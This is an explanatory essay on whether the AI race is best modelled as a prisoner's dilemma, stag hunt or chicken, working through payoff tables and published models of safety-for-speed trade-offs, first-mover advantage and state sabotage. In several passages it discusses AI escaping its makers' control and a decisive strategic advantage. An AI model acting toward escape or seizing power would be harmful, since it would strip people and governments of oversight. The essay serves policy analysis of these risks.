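# Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt, or something else?

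## The games and the payoffs that tell them apart

The AI race is the competition among companies and states to build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) first. The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the main states are the United States and China. People often defend racing by saying that everyone would prefer to go slower, but nobody can while a rival keeps going. Arguments about this defence draw heavily on game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results also depend on what others choose. Some writers call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma, some call it a stag hunt or a game of chicken, and some deny that it is a true race. The three games differ in how the players rank the same four outcomes.

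The simplest model has two developers, A and B, each of which may be a company or a state. Each can race, which means developing AI as fast as possible with less safety, or hold back, which means going slower with more. Neither knows the other's choice when it makes its own. Four letters cover one developer's possible payoffs:

- R (reward): both hold back.
- T (temptation): it races while the other holds back.
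- P (punishment): both race.
- S (the "sucker's payoff"): it holds back while the other races.

In the table below, as in all those that follow, A's payoff comes first in each cell and B's second.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | R, R | S, T |
| A races | T, S | P, P |

Two ideas are enough to solve such a table. A dominant strategy is a choice that is best for a player whatever the other player does. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone, though the result need not be good for anybody. Zagare and Slantchev, in *Game Theory and Other Modeling Approaches*, credit John Nash with proving in 1951 that every finite game of this kind has at least one equilibrium.

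Scholars of international relations worked out most of this vocabulary to describe arms races and crises between states. Glenn Snyder's 1971 article, which *The Deterrence Project* (Zagare, 2018) calls seminal, compared the prisoner's dilemma and chicken as models of international politics. The stag hunt became prominent later, through *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978). According to *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War* (O'Neill, 1990), the other two games had overshadowed it until then, and game theorists who knew of it tended to dismiss it as trivial.

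### The prisoner's dilemma

A prisoner's dilemma has the ranking T > R > P > S. Here, 4 is the best outcome and 1 is the worst.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by racing. Racing is therefore dominant for A, and by the same reasoning it is dominant for B. Both race and each gets 2, though each would have got 3 if both had held back. Holding back together is not an equilibrium, because either developer could raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by racing while the other held back.

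The prisoner's dilemma gets its name from a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. In the version told in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985), the authorities can convict both only on a minor charge unless one informs on the other. Informing shortens a prisoner's own sentence whatever the other does, so both inform and both serve longer than if they had kept quiet.

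### The stag hunt

Now exchange the top two outcomes and leave the rest alone. The ranking becomes R > T > P > S.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B races, A still does better by racing, getting 2 instead of 1. But if B holds back, A now does better by holding back, getting 4 instead of 3. Each developer does best by matching the other, so neither choice is dominant. Both racing and both holding back are equilibria, because a developer that switched alone would do worse. The cells where only one developer races are not equilibria, because either developer would gain by matching the other.

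The stag hunt takes its name from a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Any of them can leave to chase a rabbit, which is a smaller but surer meal. Jervis applied the game to disarmament, where each state ranks mutual disarmament first, being armed while others are disarmed second, an arms competition third, and being disarmed while others are armed last.

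A prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt differ only in whether T, the payoff for defecting while the other side cooperates, is larger than R, the payoff for mutual cooperation. Much of the dispute about AI is over this comparison. One side ranks a solo win first, while the other ranks mutual restraint first because an unsafe AI could harm its own builder.

Analysts can easily leave the comparison out by accident. Jervis reproduces a 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might also build one. The army considered what would happen if only Britain built, if only Russia built, and if both built, and concluded that Britain should build. It left out the case in which neither builds, and Jervis notes that this omission strongly biased the analysis. In this report's notation, the army estimated T, S and P but not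 R. Without R, an analyst cannot tell a prisoner's dilemma from a stag hunt and will recommend racing in both.

### Chicken

Chicken also swaps one pair of outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma ranking, this time the bottom two. The ranking becomes T > R > S > P, so each side's worst outcome is that both race.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| A races | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

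If B holds back, A does better by racing, because it gets 4 rather than 3. If B races, A does better by holding back, because it gets 2 rather than 1. The same is true for B, so each developer wants to do the opposite of the other. There are therefore two equilibria in which each player makes a definite choice, and in both, one developer races while the other holds back. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, since either developer could gain by racing. Zagare and Slantchev point to a third equilibrium, in which the players choose at random. With these numbers, each developer holds back half the time, so there is a one in four chance that both race.

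Chicken is named after a teenage dare in which two drivers head straight at each other, and the one who swerves loses face. O'Neill traces the image to Bertrand Russell, who compared the nuclear arms race to this dare in 1957. Anatol Rapoport turned it into the familiar payoff table in 1965.

### Deadlock, and restraint as the dominant choice

Two other rankings remove the puzzle. In deadlock, T > P > R > S, so racing is dominant, and both players prefer a race to mutual restraint, so an agreement to hold back would offer no shared gain. In what Oye calls harmony, R > T and S > P, so holding back is dominant, and a developer would do it even if it knew the other was racing. Oye's example is economists who believe that open trade benefits a country whatever its partners do.

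Oye also relays a warning that anyone who sees a conflict should first consider deadlock, and only then ask why the parties failed to realise a common interest. In the tables, both players race in the equilibrium of a prisoner's dilemma, in that of deadlock, and in one of the two equilibria of a stag hunt. One therefore learns little about which game two developers are in by watching them race. One has to find out how each ranks the outcomes that did not happen, and their rankings may differ. If B has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma and A those of a stag hunt, B will race whatever A does, and A, knowing this, will race as well.

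### How much trust a stag hunt needs

Because a stag hunt has two equilibria, a developer's best choice depends on what it expects of its rival. Let q be the probability, in A's eyes, that B holds back. Then A can expect:

- from holding back: qR + (1 − q)S
- from racing: qT + (1 − q)P

Holding back is better when the first is larger than the second. Collecting terms gives q(R − T) > (1 − q)(P − S), and solving for q gives

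q > (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

The right-hand side is the trust threshold. Its numerator, P − S, is what A loses by holding back instead of racing when its rival races. R − T is what A gains by holding back instead of racing when its rival also holds back.

If R = 10, T = 8, P = 4 and S = 0, the threshold is 4 / (2 + 4), or two thirds. If A thinks there is a 70% chance that B will hold back, A's expected payoff is 7 from holding back and 6.8 from racing, so A holds back. At 60%, the expected payoffs are 6 and 6.4, so A races. A modest loss of confidence can therefore prevent the outcome that both developers like best.

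The sizes of the payoffs matter a good deal when players are unsure what the other will do. Oye wrote that in a game played once only the order of the payoffs matters in theory, which is right so long as each player knows what the other will do. In the example, a change of two points in any one payoff (R up to 12, T down to 6, P down to 2 or S up to 2) lowers the threshold from two thirds to one half. Jervis lists these changes as making cooperation more likely, along with anything that raises each side's expectation that the other will cooperate. He thought fear of the sucker's payoff was the strongest force of all. A hunter who will starve without a meal today may chase the rabbit even if he trusts his companions. The same fear appeared in the American debate over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme believed the country could survive a Soviet lead, while advocates held that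 if the Soviets got there first "catastrophe becomes all but certain".

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, support the trust threshold by modeling where the doubt comes from. In their model, each player is either normal, with stag hunt payoffs, or "bad", meaning it always takes the aggressive action. A peaceful equilibrium exists only if each player believes the chance that the other is bad is no higher than a cutoff. The cutoff equals one minus the trust threshold, or one third with the numbers above.

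The trust has to be mutual. Suppose everyone knows that A is normal, but A thinks there is a 40% chance that B is bad. A will race out of caution. B may be normal and sure of A's good intentions, but it will race too because it can foresee that A will. Even when mistrust is low, a race by both remains an equilibrium, since a developer that expects the other to race does better by racing too.

Cooperation is harder with more rivals. Suppose A faces four rivals who decide independently, and any one of them can spoil the hunt. Each must then hold back with a probability of about 90% for the chance that all four do so to reach two thirds.

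### What each game calls for

A prisoner's dilemma calls for enforcement that changes the payoffs. Promises do not help, because a player that believes its rival's promise still has the same reason to race. In the table above, a penalty of more than one point on racing would make holding back dominant. If the penalty fell only on a developer that raced alone, T would drop below R and the game would become a stag hunt. That would be an improvement, but each developer would still have to trust the other to hold back.

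States have no authority above them to impose penalties, so Oye looks to repetition as a substitute. If the players expect to meet again, each can punish a betrayal by racing in later rounds. Suppose one player races while its rival holds back, and the rival then races in every later round. The first player gains one point now (4 instead of 3) but loses one point in each later round (2 instead of 3). Restraint is the better choice when the chance of a further round is always above one half. For this to work, Oye says, players must be able to detect a betrayal and respond to it, and no round may change the payoffs of later ones very much. A surprise attack that cripples the other side fails the second condition, and so would an AI that settled the contest for good.

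In a stag hunt, nobody gains by breaking an agreement that the others keep, so penalties are not strictly necessary. The players need assurance that the others will keep it. Promises alone provide little assurance because T is larger than P. A developer that plans to race gets 8 if its rival holds back and only 4 if its rival races, so it would make the same promise as an honest developer. Verification helps more. Suppose A moves first, B sees the move, and a normal B copies it. If A races, both race and A gets 4. If A holds back, it gets 10 from a normal B and 0 from a bad one. A then does better on average by holding back if it thinks the chance that B is normal is above 40%. Without verification, that chance would have to be above two thirds.

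That advantage depends on B seeing A's move correctly. Acemoglu and Wolitzky allow for the second player mistaking restraint for aggression. If B makes this mistake 10% of the time and races in response, A needs about 44% confidence instead of 40%. If B makes it 40% of the time, A again needs two-thirds confidence, so it gains nothing by moving first in the open.

Chicken calls for credible commitment, which can do harm as well as good. A developer that visibly cannot stop forces its rival to give way. Zagare and Slantchev describe a school of Cold War strategists, the most influential being Thomas Schelling, who recommended such tactics, including feigning irrationality and deliberately giving up control. If both players use these tactics, they collide. According to Oye, repeating the game can make matters worse, because each driver may refuse to swerve today to earn a reputation that makes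 the other swerve tomorrow. For both to hold back, each has to bind itself so that it would lose more than it gained by racing alone. Oye's examples include firms that invest in equipment they can use only while an agreement lasts, so they would lose heavily by breaking it.

Where holding back is dominant, a developer would race only by mistake, so good information is enough to prevent racing. Suppose the true payoffs are R = 4, T = 3, S = 2 and P = 1, but a developer believes that T, the payoff for winning alone, is 5. It now ranks the outcomes as in chicken, so it will race whenever it expects its rival to hold back, and will get 3 instead of 4. Correcting its estimate of T would remove the mistake. Governments have attempted this kind of teaching. According to Oye, American negotiators in the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks tried to instruct their Soviet counterparts in the logic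 of mutual assured destruction.

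## The case that it is a prisoner's dilemma

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives an early formal argument that developers will race even though everyone loses as a result. It began as a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and became a journal article in 2016. In its model, each developer chooses how much safety to give up for speed, rather than just whether to race or hold back. All the developers may cut corners, though all would do better if none did.

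### Trading safety for speed

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winning team's safety level.

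The team that builds a working AI gets a payoff of 1, and every other team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A disaster gives everyone 0. The parameter µ sets how much capability matters relative to skimping on precautions. Differences in capability mostly decide who wins when µ is large, but a team can gain a lot by skimping when it is small.

In the simplest version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this close to the truth for AI research at the time, since groups knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. All teams then choose the same s in equilibrium, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one of them lowers its safety by a small amount ε:

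- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − s(1 − e) = se, so the expected gain is εse/µ.
- It might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now more likely by ε to cause a disaster. The expected loss is ε/n.

In equilibrium the gain and the loss balance. Setting se/µ equal to 1/n gives

s = µ/(en),

or s = 1 if the formula gives more than 1.

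With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 1, the formula gives a safety level of 0.5. Each team wins half the time, and half of those wins produce a working AI, so each expects a payoff of 0.25. If both were fully safe, each would expect 0.5.

Full safety is not an equilibrium because a team can gain by trimming its precautions. By the rules of the model, the best reply to a fully safe rival is a safety level of about 0.82, which wins the race about two thirds of the time. If 1 and 0.82 were the only levels available, the expected payoffs would be these:

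| | B's safety is 1 | B's safety is 0.82 |
|---|---|---|
| A's safety is 1 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.34, 0.54 |
| A's safety is 0.82 | 0.54, 0.34 | 0.41, 0.41 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, with T = 0.54, R = 0.50, P = 0.41 and S = 0.34. But the teams can choose even lower safety levels. The best reply to 0.82 is about 0.70, the best reply to 0.70 is about 0.62, and so on down towards 0.5, where neither team gains by moving. A team that jumped straight from 1 to 0.5 against a fully safe rival would get only 0.44, less than the 0.50 it would get by staying at 1. The model is therefore better described as a chain of small prisoner's dilemmas than as one large one, and no single safety level is dominant.

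The risk of disaster rises with more teams and falls with less enmity. With five teams and the other numbers unchanged, safety falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 0.8. With two teams and e = 0.5, the formula gives full safety and no risk, because the advantage of winning over losing is half what it was. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggested that teams merge, start joint projects and share technology.

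*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026) reaches a similar result about the number of firms when they divide scarce resources between speed and safety. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most or all of the mental work humans do. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry puts more of them into speed, and the risk of "doom" when AGI arrives rises. Above a certain market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

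These results depend heavily on enmity, e, which runs from 0, where a team does not care who builds the AI, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues left out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. Enmity also determines how much worse a disaster is than losing. Suppose a team values winning at 1, losing at 0 and a disaster at −99. On the model's scale, where a disaster is 0 and winning is 1, losing is worth 0.99, so e is only 0.01. Two such teams would be fully safe unless µ were below 0.02. With µ = 1, two teams cut safety only if e is above 0.5, meaning a rival's victory is more than half as bad for them as a disaster.

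### When knowing more is dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams may take more risks when they know more about their own and each other's capabilities. Take two teams with e = 1 and µ = 2. Their formulas give the following risks of disaster:

| What teams know | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0 |
| Their own capability only | 1/3 |
| Every team's capability | 5/12 |

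With no information, s = 2/(1 × 2) = 1, so both teams are fully safe. If each team knows only its own capability, it sets its safety at half that capability. A weak team will probably lose unless it takes risks, while a strong one can be careful and still have a good chance of winning. The stronger team still wins, and its capability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3 and the risk of disaster is 1/3.

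If everyone knows everything, only the leader's margin over the runner-up matters. To overtake, the runner-up must set its safety below the leader's by more than that margin. With e = 1, the runner-up gets nothing if the leader succeeds, so it would accept any risk short of certain disaster for a chance of winning. The leader stays ahead by lowering its own safety to equal its margin, so that the runner-up could not overtake even with no precautions. A leader ahead by 0.2 therefore runs an 80% risk of disaster. Averaged over all possible margins, the risk is 5/12.

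The order of the last two cases can change. If µ and e are both 0.5, the risk is 50% when teams know nothing, 78% when they know only their own capability and 67% when they know everyone's. When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can also reduce the risk, because a weak team becomes less likely to win. With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%.

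This is not enough to conclude that AI developers should keep secrets. Armstrong and colleagues noted that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements, and later models of visibility have reopened the question.

### Two countries and a shared cost

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) took a different approach in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for RAND, an American research institute. Despite the title, they worked out when the race would be a prisoner's dilemma rather than assuming that it is one.

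Two countries each choose between racing and holding back, and exactly one of them will build AGI first. The first country gets A and the second gets B, which is also positive because the second country can adopt the technology later. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one races, the country that held back still comes first with probability x, which is less than one half. Racing by either country imposes a cost c on both, representing dangers such as loss of control, misuse or war. One country's expected payoffs are:

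- R = (A + B)/2
- T = (1 − x)A + xB − c
- P = (A + B)/2 − c
- S = xA + (1 − x)B − c

T is larger than R when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

On the left, A − B is the first-mover advantage, and 0.5 − x is how much a country improves its chance of being first by racing alone. If their product is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, the game is a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

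Suppose A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3. The left side is then 0.2 × 80 = 16, and which game it is depends on whether the shared cost is above or below 16.

| Shared cost c | R | T | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 66 | 50 | 34 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 30 | 60 | 46 | 30 | 14 | Stag hunt |

In the stag hunt, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will also hold back is above 16/c, where c is the cost. This trust threshold is 53% when the cost is 30 and 16% when the cost is 100.

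A country that is sure its rival will race does better by racing too, however large c is, even if c stands for human extinction. Once one country races, both bear the full cost whether or not the second joins in. Joining in raises the second country's chance of being first from 30% to 50%, which is worth 16 points.

That conclusion comes from treating c as fixed, which Abraham and colleagues list among the limitations of their model. Two racing countries may well be more dangerous than one, since each has less time for safety and each may build an AI that escapes control. If the cost is 10 when one country races and 30 when both do, then T = 66, R = 60, S = 34 and P = 30, which makes the game chicken. Abraham and colleagues dismiss chicken as unrealistic for AGI, partly because in their model the slower country would have to be more likely to win. That assumption is unnecessary if the cost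 grows as more countries race.

In this model, governments act on the cost and advantage they perceive. If c is really 30 but both governments believe it is 10, they will act as if they were in a prisoner's dilemma. The model also assumes that both make the same assessment. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the United States and China will keep racing as long as both think the advantage outweighs the risk. If both came to think the risk outweighs the advantage, they would still need ways to verify each other's restraint.

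### Repeating the choice

Repetition can sustain restraint in a prisoner's dilemma, but AGI would end the game. Abraham and colleagues model this by having both countries choose whether to race in each round until AGI arrives. The probability that it does not arrive in a given round is p, and until it does, the countries collect returns from their existing AI. They may agree to hold back on the understanding that if either races, both will race from then on.

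When c = 10, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if played once. If it is repeated and we ignore the returns along the way, two countries that always hold back each expect 60. A country that races instead gets 66 if AGI arrives in that round and 50 if the game continues, because both countries then race until the end. If p is the chance that the game continues, the expected payoff from racing is 66(1 − p) + 50p, which is below 60 when p is above 0.375. Restraint can therefore last as long as the chance that AGI arrives in the current round is below 62.5%.

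Restraint is harder to sustain if a country earns much more from its existing AI by racing while the other holds back, and easier if both earn more from theirs when both hold back than when both race.

Two assumptions in the example favour restraint. Each country notices at once when the other starts racing, which in practice would require good verification. The chance of AGI arriving is also the same in every round, though Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that it may rise as knowledge accumulates. If both countries came to think the next round would almost certainly be the last, the threat of future racing would do little to deter them, just when the temptation to race was greatest.

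*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, gives a more pessimistic analysis. Root starts from a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other. Root then adds repeated play, preemptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that AGI breakthroughs might make possible, and finds that each strengthens the incentive to compete. Cooperation becomes possible when Root includes the cumulative risks that both countries share, such as misuse and AI that does not do what its makers intend.

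The two RAND papers disagree about repetition but agree that a large enough shared danger can make cooperation possible. It is uncertain how far sabotage would go. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a researcher who has also worked with RAND colleagues on the subject, argues that neither country can credibly threaten to stop the other's AI programme by sabotage without using nuclear weapons. Deterrence needs a threat serious enough to stop a rival, but sabotage that only delayed a rival could still be worthwhile for a country in a prisoner's dilemma.

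### How large is the first-mover advantage?

The argument that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on there being a large prize for coming first. Its advocates usually expect AGI to give the winner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to take control over everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that AGI would bring such an advantage.

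They represent the racing view with the payoffs T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0. First they lower P to 1, because a race would make several kinds of catastrophe more likely. This makes a race worse for everyone, but the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. Then they lower T to 3, because winning alone may bring less than people expect.

Their main reason is that an advantage over today's AI is different from an advantage over a close rival. A very advanced AI, say at level 30, might dominate a country whose AI was at level 15, but not necessarily one at level 29. The winner would need a long lead, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue would be hard to get. A follower can train its own system on the outputs of the leader's. States can steal models, and people generally rate AI companies' security at 2 or 3 on a five-point scale, where 5 would stop even the best-resourced states. A country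 that feared domination could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres. Even a long lead might be slow to produce military power, which depends on large numbers of weapons as well as good software.

CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, takes a similar view of the United States and China. It argues that whichever country built AGI first would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence, and might find some uses unworkable or too expensive.

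In the RAND model, all of this reduces the first-mover advantage, A − B. With x = 0.3 and a shared cost of 10, the game is a prisoner's dilemma only if that advantage is above 50. If easy copying and slow adoption cut A from 100 to 65 while B stayed at 20, the advantage would fall to 45, and the game would become a stag hunt.

In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revised table, T and R are both 3, so a country does equally well by racing or holding back if its rival holds back. If the rival races, the country gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is no longer strictly dominant, but it is never worse than holding back and sometimes better, so a country with any doubt that its rival will hold back would still race. Trusting the rival to hold back would give a country a reason to do the same only if T were below R. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no rival is certain to race,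 and that a country makes its rival more likely to race by racing itself. They do not claim that a country should hold back if its rival is certain to race.

The most serious reply to their doubts about the prize is the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research, the better AI speeds it up further, and a short lead quickly becomes a long one. Followers might then have no time to copy or steal the technology, or to build weapons. If A were 500 instead of 100, the shared cost would have to exceed 96, rather than 16, to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

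Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that a country has a decisive advantage only if it controls the AI, and that it would be most likely to lose control in a very fast and careless takeoff. This is a good reason to expect a higher c, but it does not show that the prize would be small if the winner kept control. A government confident of keeping control could accept all their claims about the speed of an intelligence explosion and still see itself in a prisoner's dilemma. They grant that their reasons for doubting a long lead are not conclusive, since developers might use AI to improve their security, and nobody knows how far rivals would go to stop them.

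## The case that it is a stag hunt, a game of chicken or no race at all

A government that doubts it could control its own AI has less to gain from finishing first. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) uses three simple games to examine how this doubt changes the incentive to race. Grace was responding to people who feared that AI might cause human extinction but dismissed slowing it down, often because they thought someone less careful would then win.

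### Three games with the same stakes

In all three games, racing costs 1. A player that races alone takes everything the other owns, so one gains 10 and the other loses 10. The first game is an ordinary arms race:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −10, 9 |
| A races | 9, −10 | −1, −1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. In the second game, which Grace calls the suicide race, everything is destroyed if anybody races. Each player loses 10, and any player that raced loses 1 more.

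| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −10, −11 |
| A races | −11, −10 | −11, −11 |

Holding back is now the dominant strategy. A does better by holding back, by 11 points if B holds back and by 1 point if B races, so A has no reason to race even if B does. Grace compares this to eating sand, which the whole world avoids without a treaty because people know it is bad to eat.

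The third game, the "safety-or-suicide race", has a 50% chance of destruction if anybody races. If the players survive, the arms race rules apply. Each payoff is therefore halfway between those in the first two tables:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| A races | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

This is a stag hunt, since R = 0, T = −1, P = −6 and S = −10. A loses 1 point by racing if B holds back, but gains 4 by racing if B races. The trust threshold is 4/(1 + 4), so A should hold back only if it is more than 80% sure that B will.

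### How likely disaster has to be

The same method works for any probability of doom. If p is the chance that racing destroys everything, whether one player races or both do, the payoffs are:

- R = 0
- T = 9 − 20p
- P = −1 − 10p
- S = −10

T falls below R when p passes 0.45, and P falls below S when p passes 0.9. Between these two values the game is a stag hunt with a trust threshold of 0.9/p − 1.

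| Chance of doom p | T | P | S | Game | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | −3 | −10 | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust is not enough |
| 0.5 | −1 | −6 | −10 | Stag hunt | 80% |
| 0.7 | −5 | −8 | −10 | Stag hunt | 29% |
| 0.95 | −10 | −10.5 | −10 | Holding back is dominant | None |

In RAND's model, a country that is sure its rival will race does better by racing too, however large the shared danger. Here, racing too protects a player's possessions only if the world survives. That protection is worth 10(1 − p), which is less than the cost of racing when p is above 0.9.

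Grace reports that the median machine learning researcher in surveys put the chance of AI destroying humanity at about 5–10%. With these stakes, that is well within the range where the race is a prisoner's dilemma. But the stakes are invented, as she says, and they treat losing to a rival as equal to extinction, with a loss of 10 for the player in either case.

Some people have talked as if losing to a rival were worse than catastrophe. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials in an AI race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind. They contrast this with the physicist Arthur Compton, who would accept at most a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

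Suppose extinction has a payoff of −100 and losing still has a payoff of −10. The game becomes a stag hunt when p passes about 8%, instead of 45%. At a 10% risk, a player needs to be 80% confident that the other will hold back before doing the same. At a 50% risk, the player needs to be only 8% confident. The upper cutoff stays at 90%, because extinction is equally bad whoever causes it.

If the harm from extinction is set back to 10 and the harm from losing is only 2, the lower cutoff returns to 45% but the upper one falls to 50%. Above 50%, a player would hold back even if it knew its rival was racing. Mutual restraint is therefore stable because players fear extinction, and a player joins a race its rival has started because it fears losing. A government may fear both strongly, and would then keep an agreement it trusted but race hard if it thought the other side was cheating.

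### When two racers are worse than one

So far, a second racer has added nothing to the danger. Let p1 be the risk when one player races and p2 the risk when both do. With Grace's original stakes, and p2 at least as high as p1, there are four possibilities:

| | p2 below 0.9 | p2 above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| p1 below 0.45 | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
| p1 above 0.45 | Stag hunt | Holding back is dominant |

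If p1 = 0.2 and p2 = 0.95, then T = 5, R = 0, S = −10 and P = −10.5. This is a game of chicken, though a player gains only half a point by giving way if the other races. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, each races about 91% of the time, and both race about 83% of the time.

The race becomes a game of chicken more easily when losing is less terrible. If losing has a payoff of -5 and p1 is still 0.2, p2 only has to be above 0.5. Even that is a large jump, since two projects that each had an independent 20% chance of causing disaster would together have a 36% chance. For the combined risk to rise above 50%, competition would have to make both projects a good deal more careless.

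*A Theory of International AI Coordination* (2018), a prize essay in the *Yale Review of International Studies*, applies the game of chicken to AI. Its example is two states that have each built a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than humans, but have not released it and do not know whether it will be safe. According to the essay, such standoffs will probably be rare, because states developing a technology usually have many opportunities to coordinate.

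Judging by the essay's own numbers, chicken could arise without a standoff. A beneficial AI is worth 10 to each state and a harmful one is worth −9. A state working alone has an even chance of producing either, while a joint programme has a 90% chance of success and splits the benefits equally. A state that defects keeps its share of the joint programme and adds its own project. The payoffs are T = 4.1, R = 3.6, S = −0.9 and P = −4. The worst outcome is for both to race, because each state then bears the risks of two projects. The calculation counts the harm twice if both projects fail, but counting it once still gives chicken.

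In another example, the essay sets the harm from a harmful AI at 17 and the benefit from a beneficial one at only 7. Each state then does better by cooperating whatever the other does, as in the suicide race, though the essay calls this example a stag hunt.

Hendrycks and colleagues take the nuclear standoff as their model. They argue that states will deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that attempts it, using anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, which *A Theory of International AI Coordination* lists among the classic cases of chicken.

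A threat of sabotage reduces T, the payoff for racing alone. In Grace's game with a 20% risk of doom, T is 5. Suppose sabotage stops a lone racer before it can either win or cause a disaster, so that it loses only the 1 it spent. If sabotage works more than five times in six, the expected payoff for racing alone falls below zero and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt.

This leaves out the risk to the saboteur. If the target might retaliate, each side has a reason to dare the other to give way, as in chicken. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence could slow AI progress but probably not stop it for good. They also warn that if projects became well protected against cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of ballistic attack would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

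### Problems of assurance

Writers on AI governance often describe a problem of trust without calling it a stag hunt. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) describe a "race to the bottom" on safety among companies as a collective action problem. Under an older definition of such problems, each party does better by defecting "regardless of what others do", which makes defection dominant. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield replace that phrase with "given what we expect others will do", so their definition also covers a stag hunt whose players expect each other to race. But elsewhere they write that the race to the bottom has a single equilibrium, which fits a prisoner's dilemma better.

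They say five conditions favour cooperation. One is high trust between companies, and the other four are the payoff changes Jervis listed: higher R and S, and lower T and P.

Askell and colleagues also doubt that coming first is always valuable. A company that enters a market later can learn from the leader's research and wait until the regulations are clearer. Some studies find that these advantages often outweigh those of being first. Askell and colleagues therefore present their analysis as a study of pessimistic scenarios, in which the first-mover advantage is at least moderate.

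The same danger can often be described as more than one game. Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GT-HARMBENCH*, associate races to build more capable AI with the prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship with chicken and the adoption of safe practices with the stag hunt. They also had a language model, GPT-5.1, match about 1,600 catalogued AI risks to six standard games. It classified 604 of them as strategic interactions between several parties and matched each of these to three games on average. They had told the model to be inclusive, which raised the average. Still, a verbal description rarely includes enough about the payoffs to rule out the other games.

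### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) makes the clearest argument that governments are in a stag hunt, which it calls a trust dilemma. The title refers to proposals for an American project to build superintelligence, modelled on the Manhattan Project. Supporters of such a race assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. The paper accepts both assumptions but argues that they make a race ruinous.

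First, a state that expected its rival to gain such an advantage would have good reason to attack before the project was finished. The leader could avoid an attack if its rival did not understand the stakes, but then the rival would not be racing. The leader could try secrecy, but a project this large would be hard to hide. The rival might also hold off because it expected to win, but only if the race were very close, which would leave no time to spare for safety. Spying poses a further dilemma for the leader, because its rival will keep up if it can steal the technology and may attack if it cannot.

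Second, the advantage would probably be decisive only if AI improved very quickly, which is also when Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect a loss of control to be most likely. A system that could defeat any army would also threaten the state that built it if that state lost control of it.

The third danger is that an AI that could overpower other states would also give the few people in charge of it enormous power over their own country. An American victory might therefore destroy the democracy it was meant to protect.

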